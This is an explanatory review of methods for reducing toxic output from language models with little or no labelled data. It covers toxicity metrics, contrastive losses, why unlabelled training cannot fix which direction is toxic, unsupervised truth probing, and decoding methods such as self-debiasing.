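# Reducing toxic output from language models without labelled toxicity data: contrastive and unsupervised methods and their limits

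## Toxic text, labels and contrastive losses

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, mostly from the web. Some of that writing consists of insults, threats and slurs, which researchers call toxic, so the model can produce toxic text too. Detoxification is any change to the model, its training text or its decoding (the way it picks each next word) that makes toxic output less likely.

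Most detoxification methods learn from text that has been labelled toxic or non-toxic, either by people or by a classifier trained on people's labels. Labels are expensive, and *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) points out that large enough collections do not exist for many languages and many kinds of abuse. Several groups have therefore tried to do without them. Some contrast a model with its own toxic behaviour, some train it on pairs of texts it generated, and others add a contrastive loss, a training objective that pulls chosen texts together and pushes others apart. How far each method avoids labels depends on what counts as a label, which is not obvious.

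### Why a harmless opening can end in abuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, write it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

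Training a language model raises the probability of the tokens that came next in the training text. This objective does not reward politeness. If an obscenity often follows a certain phrase on web pages in the training text, a well-trained model gives it a high probability after that phrase. To generate text, a program repeatedly draws one token and appends it to the text, so an obscenity, once drawn, becomes context for everything after it.

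*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of GPT-2's training text was toxic. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, but much of the detoxification literature uses it. A classifier rated 4.3% of its training documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of the corpus, the figure was 2.1%.

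Those shares are small. But when they gave five language models openings that the same classifier had scored as non-toxic, and had each model continue each opening 25 times, each model produced at least one toxic continuation for between 44% and 60% of the openings. The non-toxic openings that led every model to produce toxic text often ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

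GPT-2's output may even be more toxic than its training text. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) scored 5,000 samples of the training text and found an average toxicity of 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stories that GPT-2 wrote from ordinary creative-writing prompts averaged about 0.21. They attribute the gap to GPT-2 spreading its probability a little too evenly, so that rare words, including obscene ones, come up too often. That cannot fully explain the gap, because the average stays near 0.21 when GPT-2 samples only from the ten most likely tokens. Some of the gap may also be due to genre, since the comparison is between fiction and web pages.

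### How the studies measure toxicity

The scores in most of these studies come from Perspective API, a free classifier run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic from 0.5 upwards. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn against reading a score as the share of readers who would object, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, which no real body of text is. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will end on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to use it to rescore old outputs.

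Gehman and colleagues used the classifier to build the standard test set, which shares its name with their paper. They took sentences from the open replica of GPT-2's corpus, 25,000 from each of four equal ranges of toxicity score, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The prompts average about twelve tokens. About 22,000 of them are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not. A "challenging" subset of 1,225 prompts led all five unmodified models to produce highly toxic text. The toxicity scores can change when Perspective API is updated. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring with a later version that moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way.

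Two measures go with the dataset. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a fixed number of continuations of a prompt, usually 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Here is an invented case with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
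|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.04, 0.12, 0.09, 0.31 | 0.31 | no |
| C | 0.02, 0.85, 0.55, 0.07 | 0.85 | yes |

Expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.85) / 3, or 0.59. Toxicity probability is two out of three, or 0.67. The plain average of all twelve scores is 0.24. The first two measures describe the worst of several tries, so they look alarming even for models whose typical output is mild.

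They also depend heavily on the number of tries. If every continuation had the same chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − p)^25, and a p of only 2.6% would be enough to produce GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. The real average is somewhat higher because prompts differ. With ten tries, the same model would score 0.23.

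Toxicity scores also depend on the classifier, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API to score GPT-2 Large's output on non-toxic prompts and got a toxicity probability of 52.0%. In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) sampled from the same model in nearly the same way, but scored the output with a classifier they had trained themselves and got 38.2%.

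A model that answers every prompt with a row of full stops would do splendidly on both toxicity measures. To catch such degeneration, studies add a measure of fluency and one of variety. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A model that gives each token of a text a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Researchers use perplexity in two ways. Liu and colleagues compute the perplexity of a detoxified model's output under a larger model, to check whether the output reads like ordinary prose. Schick and colleagues compute the detoxified model's own perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text, to measure how much detoxification has damaged its general command of language.

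Low perplexity does not guarantee quality, because a text that repeats one phrase is very easy to predict. The distinct n-gram score detects this repetition. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) divided by the length of the text. For example, "fine fine fine fine" has one distinct word out of four, so it scores 0.25 for single words.

### The standard contrastive loss

Contrastive losses come from work on representations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes to stand for a text or an image. The aim there is to place related items close together. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the loss that became standard, InfoNCE. A common version, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses, is this, averaged over many examples:

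$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}+e^{s(u,v_1)/\tau}+\dots+e^{s(u,v_K)/\tau}}$$

The vector u represents the anchor, which is the starting text. The vector v₀ represents the positive sample, which training should pull towards the anchor, and v₁ to v_K represent K negative samples, which training should push away. Cosine similarity, s, runs from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The whole fraction is the probability of picking the positive sample from the K + 1 candidates when candidates closer to the anchor are more likely to be picked.

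Suppose the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to the positive sample and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. At a temperature of 0.1, the fraction is above 0.99 and the loss is almost zero, so this example contributes little to training. If the temperature stays at 0.5 but the positive sample swaps roles with the negative at 0.2, the only change to the calculation is which text goes in the numerator. The loss rises to 1.64, and training pulls the vectors in a different direction.

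Detoxification requires knowing which side of a contrast is toxic (the polarity), and InfoNCE does not supply this information. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the optimal score for a text x in a context c is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), which is how much likelier x is as a positive sample than as a negative one. Training therefore picks up whatever distinguishes the source of the positives from the source of the negatives. If toxicity does not distinguish them, the loss does not directly push the model to separate toxic text from polite text.

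*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) applies the contrastive loss both with and without human labels, to sentences unrelated to toxicity. The unlabelled version passes each sentence through a network twice. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes the two vectors slightly different, and these form the positive pair. Other sentences in the same batch are the negatives. The labelled version uses datasets in which people had written, for a given sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. The first is the positive and the second an extra negative. On a test of sentence similarity, the unlabelled version reached a correlation of 82.5 with human ratings and the labelled version 86.2. Both versions are contrastive learning, so a method described as contrastive may or may not use human labels.

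### Methods that use labels

The unlabelled methods compete with a handful of labelled ones, the simplest of which is domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), or further training on selected text. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović et al., 2020) proposed it for adapting a model to a field such as biomedicine. For detoxification, the selected text is web pages with low Perspective API scores.

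Three others leave the model's weights alone and intervene during decoding:

- PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, uses gradients from a small classifier to push the model's internal activations away from toxic output at each step. It is slow, so Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt for it, which probably flattered it.
- GeDi relies on a second, smaller model that has learned from labelled text to write in a toxic and a non-toxic mode. Bayes' rule turns the two modes' probabilities into an estimate, for every candidate token, of whether the text is still on the non-toxic side.
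- DExperts adds two fine-tuned models to the original, an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. The next token comes from the scores z + α(z⁺ − z⁻), where z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores of the original, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength.

Preference training adjusts a model's weights according to which outputs somebody prefers. PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-reward outputs more probable, with a clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes in a single update. The reward usually comes from a separate model trained on human preferences. DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The labels are external to both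 algorithms, since they enter through the reward in PPO and the choice of preferred answer in DPO. That reward or choice can be based on a model's own judgments instead of a person's.

### A ladder of supervision

It helps to sort methods by what their makers had to supply about toxicity, from least direct to most direct:

| Rung | What the researchers supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw text | Text that nobody has selected for toxicity | The unlabelled version of SimCSE |
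| 2. Description | A phrase that names the unwanted language | Schick and colleagues; Leong and colleagues |
| 3. Provoking prompts | Openings known to draw toxic continuations | Xu and colleagues |
| 4. Second model | An instruction to another model to write toxic text | A chatbot that rewrites a polite sentence as an insult |
| 5. Classifier | Scores from a trained toxicity classifier | DAPT, PPLM |
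| 6. Human labels | People's marks on individual texts | DExperts |

"Unsupervised" normally means that nobody labelled the training examples with the right answers. Rungs 1 to 4 all meet that definition, so a paper on any of them can accurately use the word in its title. Schick and colleagues write of models that discard unwanted behaviour in a "fully unsupervised fashion", yet their method needs a description of the behaviour. Xu and colleagues call their method "supervision-free", but it needs toxic prompts. Both papers, and the one by Leong and colleagues, use the prefix "self-" just as loosely in their titles.

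A hidden label is toxicity information that enters a supposedly unlabelled method indirectly. Xu and colleagues, for example, fed GPT-2 the 5,000 most toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, collected about 130,000 toxic texts from it, and fine-tuned a second GPT-2 on them to serve as the toxic side of a contrast. Nobody labelled those texts, but Perspective API had ranked the prompts by toxicity, and Jigsaw had trained Perspective API on comments that people had annotated. One of the paper's two tests uses the same 5,000 prompts and again measures toxicity with Perspective API.

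The leak is smaller when the method uses a written description. Schick and colleagues adapted their descriptions from Perspective API's definitions and also used Perspective API for scoring, so they expected other wordings to do worse. They tested this on a related task, in which a model classifies text as toxic or not. The wording hardly mattered for the largest GPT-2. Two even larger models, from the T5 family, did better with Perspective API's definition, and the smaller GPT-2 models were no better than chance when the prompt just said "toxic language". This suggests that a description helps somewhat even when a model has already learned the concept, and can be essential when it has not.

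Toxic text generated by a second model may depend indirectly on human labels, even though the person who requests it labels nothing. If the second model is a chatbot, its developers have probably trained it on human ratings of rude and harmful answers, and the toxic text it writes reflects some of that information.

The ladder ranks the kind of help a method uses, not the amount. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 human-labelled toxic comments, with a matching number of non-toxic ones, were enough for their method to match GeDi. One researcher could label that many by hand in an afternoon. Ranking 100,000 prompts by toxicity score sits three rungs lower but depends on much more labelling done at an earlier stage.

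Labels can also enter when researchers tune a finished method. Leong and colleagues supply only a pair of prefixes, one toxic and one polite. But they chose values for the method's two strength settings by trying several and looking for a good trade-off between toxicity and fluency, which requires a measure of toxicity. A method on rung 1 would also depend on labels if its developers ran it several times and kept the run with the lowest Perspective API score.

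## Theory: can unlabelled text show which direction is toxic?

The unlabelled version of SimCSE pulls the vectors of two noisy copies of each sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart. To reduce toxicity, a method must also find where the toxic sentences lie and steer the model away from them, but SimCSE's loss contains no information about either. Guessing the wrong direction can increase toxicity, as Xu and colleagues found when they reversed the sign of their contrast with a toxic model.

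### What the gradient contains

In the InfoNCE formula, write p₀ for the probability of picking the positive sample and p_k for the probability of picking negative number k. The gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training step, is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(u,v_0)}=-\frac{1-p_0}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s(u,v_k)}=\frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the similarity between the two copies of a sentence and lowers their similarity to every other sentence, most strongly for the sentences that are already closest. The strength of each push depends only on the similarities and the temperature. Training therefore pushes two insults apart exactly as hard as it pushes apart an insult and a compliment that are as similar to each other as the two insults are.

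Here is an invented example with two neutral sentences, "The soup is cold" and "The train is late", and two toxic ones, "You are an idiot" and "Nobody can stand you". Let each vector be an arrow on a circle, and let the noise be so small that the two copies of a sentence coincide. If the arrows start close together, at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, the average loss at a temperature of 0.5 is 1.31. Spreading them evenly around the circle reduces it to 0.25, but the sentences can take up the four positions in different ways:

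| Arrangement | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | soup | train | idiot | stand | 0.25 |
| B | idiot | stand | soup | train | 0.25 |
| C | soup | idiot | train | stand | 0.25 |

In A and B a straight line separates the toxic sentences from the neutral ones, but the toxic side in A is the neutral side in B. In C the two toxic sentences are opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the neutral ones. So the loss doesn't determine which region is toxic, or even whether there is one. Swapping the labels "toxic" and "neutral" without moving any arrows would also leave the loss unchanged, because the labels do not appear in it.

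A real network cannot arrange its sentence vectors as freely as we can arrange four arrows. It starts from the vectors that pretraining produced, and sentences with similar wording tend to stay near each other. This may well make an arrangement like A or B more likely than C, but the grouping would then come from the network and its earlier training rather than from the contrastive loss.

### The impossibility theorem

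Disentanglement means giving each factor that varies in the data, such as the size or colour of an object in a picture, its own coordinate in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this can't be learned from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. The result is often relevant to finding a toxic direction in unlabelled text, but it covers less than it may seem to.

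Their setting has two steps. Nature draws hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), and then produces an observation x from them. The learner sees only the observations. The theorem assumes at least two factors, and a density for them that is a product of separate densities, so that the factors are independent:

$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i),\qquad d>1$$

Under these conditions, infinitely many one-to-one functions f mix the factors z without changing their overall distribution. Almost everywhere, each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The same observations can arise whether the true factors are z or f(z). A representation that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other, and no amount of data can show which set is the true one.

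Suppose texts vary in toxicity t and formality g, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The mixtures (t + g)/√2 and (t − g)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same distribution. A learner could therefore settle on the mixtures instead of t and g and still fit the data perfectly. Reducing the first mixture would then make text less formal as well as less toxic.

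Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover real text. It requires independent factors, and toxicity surely depends on topic and formality, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors. It also requires factors with a density, such as a continuous degree of toxicity, which excludes a yes-or-no label. Most importantly, it is about arbitrary ways of generating data. Locatello and colleagues say disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge to the right solution. The theorem therefore does not rule out unlabelled detoxification, but anyone who proposes it needs to explain which assumptions make it work.

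The polarity problem is in one respect harder than the theorem implies. The theorem is about mixing factors, and reversing the sign of one factor doesn't mix it with the others. A representation that gives toxicity its own coordinate is disentangled whether high values mean abuse or courtesy. Even a perfect disentangling method would produce unnamed coordinates, and somebody would still have to find the one for toxicity and work out which end is toxic.

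Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds (starting points for training). The seed and the strength seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Images are very different from web comments, but anyone who trains several detoxifiers without labels faces the same problem of choosing between runs.

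### A parallel case: finding truth without labels

Research on whether a language model represents a statement as true has run into the polarity problem more directly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors. For each yes-or-no question, they attach the answer "Yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "No" to make another, x⁻. The probe assigns each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises

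$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the method from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. On average over five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

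The 71.2% accuracy depends on a small amount of information from labels. Swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for every question reverses all the probe's answers but doesn't change the loss. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and for each test set they used whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimise the loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions, which is a more serious problem than the sign. If h is such a property, for example whether the question contains a comma, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. A comma detector therefore does as well as a truth detector. The proof shows only that such probes exist, and training might still avoid them. To test this, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end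 of prompts about film reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the random word instead, as did contrast-consistent search from many of its 50 random starting points. In another experiment, the methods picked up the stated opinion of a character called Alice rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent. In web comments, that might be toxicity, but it might just as easily be topic, length or dialect.

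Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied the same probe to matched pairs of harmful and safe sentences in 16 models. They call a case "harm-aligned" when the probe separates the two kinds of sentence well but puts the harmful ones on the "true" side. They also add two measures of consistency, but neither changes if the harmful and safe sentences trade places, so the pairs must be labelled to show which side the harmful sentences are on.

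Burns and colleagues suggest a way to use logic alone to tell which group of statements is true and which is false. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. Toxicity has a rough equivalent, because a compliment followed by an insult is still insulting, so the joined text should fall on the toxic side. But this assumes that people judge abuse this way. The same pattern also holds for many other properties. For example, a correctly spelt sentence followed by a misspelt one still contains a misspelling. The method could therefore show which end of a known toxicity axis is toxic, but it could not show that the axis was about toxicity in the first place.

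### Contrastive losses built against repetition

Two contrastive objectives for language models do train on plain text, and their purpose is to stop degeneration. GPT-2 tends to fall into loops when it always picks the most probable next token. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, blamed this on crowded representations: within a sentence, the vectors that GPT-2 computed for different tokens had cosine similarities above 0.95. Their method, SimCTG, adds a loss to ordinary training that averages the following over all pairs of tokens in a text, where h_i is the vector for token i and ρ is a margin:

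$$\max\{0,\ \rho-1+s(h_i,h_j)\}$$

With a margin of 0.5, a pair adds nothing to the loss until its similarity exceeds 0.5, and a pair with a similarity of 0.95 adds 0.45. The negatives are the other tokens in the same text. Su and colleagues combine the loss with a decoding rule, contrastive search, which penalises candidate tokens whose vectors resemble those of earlier tokens.

They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. When the model always picked the most probable token, the new loss only reduced the share of repeated four-token runs from 62.1% to 60.2%. Under contrastive search, the loss reduced it from 32.4% to 0.3%, about the same as in human text. Most of the benefit thus depends on the decoding rule. The loss may also rarely be necessary, because *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su, 2022) later found the crowding only in the small and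 medium English versions of GPT-2, and reported good results from contrastive search on other models with no extra training.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, work on the tokens themselves. At each step of the training text, the token that actually comes next is the positive, and the preceding tokens (the last 60 in their main experiment) are the negatives. With z for a token's raw score, x_t for the next token and N for the set of negatives, their contrastive token loss is

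$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{x^-\in N}e^{\,z(x^-)-z(x_t)}\Big)$$

The gradient of the loss raises the score of the correct next token, lowers the scores of the recent tokens, and is zero for every other token in the vocabulary. Training with this loss cut repeated four-token runs from 50.9% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 18.0 to 18.7.

The same gradient shows why any drop in toxicity would be a side effect. This loss pushes down words that occurred among the last 60 tokens, whether abusive or harmless, and does not act on abusive words absent from those tokens. A model stuck repeating a slur would improve, but a model stuck repeating a weather report might start producing any other text, including abuse. SimCTG is no more selective, since it spreads out the vectors of rude and polite tokens alike.

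Neither group measured toxicity. Jiang and colleagues looked through some generated texts by hand and noticed nothing offensive, which is not surprising for a model fine-tuned on Wikipedia. Further training on clean text reduces toxicity by itself, which is how DAPT works, so any future test would need to compare the contrastive model with one trained on the same articles without the contrastive term.

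A contrastive loss can reduce toxicity or repetition, depending on which negatives are used in its pairs. *Click* (2023) applies one such loss to detoxification, sentiment steering and reducing repetition. It also compares its results with those of Cringe, which uses token-level contrast much as Jiang and colleagues do but takes its negatives from toxic samples.

### An unlabelled contrastive loss that reduced toxicity

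In *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained with a contrastive loss on unlabelled text and measured toxicity. They froze the weights of GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) and trained two prefixes. A prefix is a small block of numbers that the model treats as if it had computed them from earlier text, so different prefixes lead to different continuations. They hoped that one prefix would make the model produce toxic text and the other non-toxic text.

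The training text consisted of comments from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge with the labels removed. For each comment x, an encoder (a second GPT-2 with one extra layer) chooses the prefix z that lies closer to its own summary of the comment. The other prefix is z̄. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\omega_1\mathcal{L}_{LM}+\omega_2\mathcal{L}_{KL}+\omega_3\mathcal{L}_c$$

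The first part, with a weight of 0.8, is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the comment, given the chosen prefix. The second keeps the encoder's choice from straying too far from 50:50, and its weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. The third, with a weight of 2.0, is the contrastive term:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\max\big(m-\lVert p(z|x)-p(\bar z|x)\rVert_2,\ 0\big)^2$$

Here m is a margin, and p(z|x) is the probability that prefix z produced the comment, assuming both prefixes were equally likely beforehand. If a comment is twice as likely under prefix A as under prefix B, the two probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. They differ by 1/3, so with a margin of 0.8 the loss term is (0.8 − 0.33)², or 0.22. Training widens this gap, which makes the prefixes specialise. If A and B are swapped throughout, the loss is still 0.22.

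Qian and colleagues tested the model on the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, after removing those that Perspective API scored above 0.5. This left 203 prompts, and the model generated 20 continuations for each. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and perplexity with GPT-2 Large.

| Version | Labelled training examples | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | none | 57.4 | 37.2 |
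| With "This is a non-toxic comment:" before each prompt | none | 62.3 | 39.0 |
| Unlabelled prefixes | none | 17.6 | 100.2 |
| Unlabelled prefixes, no contrastive term | none | 60.1 | 76.7 |
| Labelled prefixes | 24 per class | 18.8 | 95.3 |
| Labelled prefixes | 1,000 per class | 31.1 | 69.2 |
| Labelled prefixes | full set | 21.7 | 85.3 |
| Labelled prefixes, no contrast between prefixes | full set | 51.7 | 78.7 |
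| PPLM | full set | 30.0 | 148.5 |
| GeDi | full set | 20.5 | 166.0 |

In the ablation, the method reduces toxicity by more than two thirds with the contrastive term but is no better than doing nothing without it. Removing the contrast between prefixes from the labelled version has a similar effect.

It is less clear that the unlabelled prefixes work better than the labelled ones, although their toxicity was lower (17.6% against 21.7%). Among the four versions that keep their contrast, the lower the toxicity, the higher the perplexity, so the unlabelled version may simply have given up more fluency to reduce toxicity. Its perplexity of 100, against 37 for the untreated model, is a large loss of fluency, and Qian and colleagues reported no human ratings for this task. They also used one fixed random seed in all their experiments, which is a weakness because the seed strongly affected the results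 of Locatello and colleagues and of Farquhar and colleagues.

The experiment uses information about toxicity in two places. First, the training cannot determine which prefix is toxic, so Qian and colleagues checked by hand after it finished. This was a single binary decision for the whole model, but without it the method would be as likely to select the toxic prefix as the non-toxic one. Second, the training text consists of comments collected to train toxicity classifiers, so toxicity is probably a more prominent difference among them than among ordinary web pages.

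The same method did much worse on film reviews, which suggests that the second point matters. The "positive" prefix raised the share of positive continuations from 56.2% to 77.6%, but the "negative" prefix slightly lowered the share of negative ones, from 43.8% to 40.7%, when it should have raised it. Qian and colleagues suspect that the encoder had sorted the reviews by something other than sentiment. If so, inspecting the results afterwards cannot help. When *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control* (2023) later adapted the prefixes to conversation, it used the labelled version, since labels for offensiveness were available.

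### Where the polarity can come from

Unlabelled text may nonetheless show which direction is toxic, because web text contains both insults and people calling them insults, objecting to them and apologising for them. A model that learns to predict such text may already associate the word "insult" with actual insults. If so, a few words are enough to identify the toxic direction without discovering it from scratch. Schick and colleagues' self-debiasing method relies on this association.

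*OPT* (2022), the report on Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, offers some indirect support. The model produced toxic text more often than two comparable models. The report tentatively suggests that unmoderated social media posts in the training text made the model both more prone to generate toxic language and better at detecting it. If so, the models that most need detoxification would also be the easiest to steer by description.

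A few words of description do not always reduce toxicity, however. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, putting the phrase "non-toxic comment" before each prompt raised toxicity from 57.4% to 62.3%. GPT-2 medium may have been too small to connect the phrase with non-toxic text. It may also matter that they used the phrase as an introduction, whereas self-debiasing uses a description to bring out toxic behaviour and then steers the model away from it.

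Every method that works has to get its polarity from somewhere, and each source comes with an assumption:

- A rule about how the property behaves, like the one Burns and colleagues propose for truth, assumes that training has already isolated the right property.
- Inspecting the finished model, as Qian and colleagues did, assumes the same, and also that a person can recognise the toxic side from a few samples.
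- A written description assumes that the model already connects the words with the behaviour.
- Example texts chosen by hand, which *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022) uses as toxic and positive contexts, have to cover the kinds of abuse that matter. They must also differ from each other in little except toxicity, or the model will steer away from the wrong thing.
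- Provoking prompts, the choice of Xu and colleagues, assume that toxic openings mostly lead to toxic continuations.
- A toxic model, which *UniDetox* (2025) contrasts with the original, must differ from it mainly in toxicity. If its makers fine-tuned it on angry forum posts, the contrast may also penalise slang.
- Pairs written by a model, the basis of *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024), assume that the writing model can produce abuse on request without changing much else about the text.
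- Classifier scores, which select the positives in *CMD* (2023), assume that the classifier is right about the texts in question, including those in dialects and on topics where it may have seen few examples.

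## Decoding experiments: subtracting a model's own toxic version

Researchers who deliberately make a language model more toxic can see which words become more likely, and can then make those words less likely. Because they know which version is toxic, they also know from the start which direction to steer. Four methods work this way, and none changes the weights of the model that writes the final text.

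| Method | Where the toxic version comes from | What the method changes | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-debiasing | A description of toxic text, placed before the prompt | Word probabilities | 2 |
| Contrastive conditioning | Examples of toxic text, placed before the prompt | Word probabilities | 6, in a tiny amount |
| Self-detoxification | A small GPT-2 trained on toxic text from a larger one | Word probabilities, among the top candidates | 3 |
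| Toxification reversal | A description of toxic text, placed before the prompt | Vectors inside the model | 2 |

### Can a model classify its own output?

Self-debiasing can only work as intended if a model connects a description such as "a threat" with actual threats. Schick and colleagues checked this first, with a test they call self-diagnosis. They give the model a text in quotation marks, followed by a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compare the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No":

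$$\text{score}=\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.04, the score is 0.6. The remaining 0.90 belongs to other words and doesn't count.

The test used sentences generated by GPT-2 and covered six attributes that Perspective API scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 sentences with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and measured how often a model's classification matched Perspective API's. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) averaged 72.7%, and Google's largest T5 model (11 billion) averaged 87.3%. The smallest GPT-2 (117 million) did no better than chance on any of the six attributes.

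These figures probably overstate how well the larger models perform, since the selection leaves out most borderline sentences. Schick and colleagues also used some labels, choosing the cut-off between "toxic" and "not toxic" on 2,000 scored examples. Almost every model did much worse when the prompt lacked the words "Question:" and "Answer:", so a low score may reflect an awkward prompt as well as missing knowledge.

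In *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2*, Kumar, Ma and Zeligson (2023) repeated the test on GPT-2 XL and got an average of about 65% on the same six attributes. They attribute the drop to a newer version of the dataset, which includes text from GPT-3.

Self-diagnosis works only on finished text. A developer could generate many texts and discard the ones flagged as toxic, but this wastes computation and fails if every text is toxic. Self-debiasing therefore acts on each word as the model generates it.

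### Self-debiasing

The model processes each prompt x twice, once as it stands and once after a prefix such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language:". Call the prompt with the prefix x⁻. For every candidate word w, the method takes the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid x^-)$$

A negative difference means that the prefix made the word more likely, which counts as a sign of toxicity. The method then multiplies the word's original probability by a factor that depends on the difference, and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one:

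$$\tilde p(w\mid x)\propto\alpha(\Delta(w))\,p(w\mid x),\qquad \alpha(\Delta)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\Delta\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta}&\text{if }\Delta<0\end{cases}$$

The decay constant λ sets the strength. Schick and colleagues never let the factor fall below 0.01, because a word with zero probability would make perplexity infinite if it appeared in the test text. They used six prefixes at once, one for each attribute, and took the lowest of the six differences for each word. Using six prefixes requires seven passes through the model instead of one.

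Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is a complete", and the prefix raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.10 to 0.13 without making any other word more likely. Subtracting the probability with the prefix from the probability without it gives −0.03.

| Decay constant | Factor | New probability of "idiot" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.024 |
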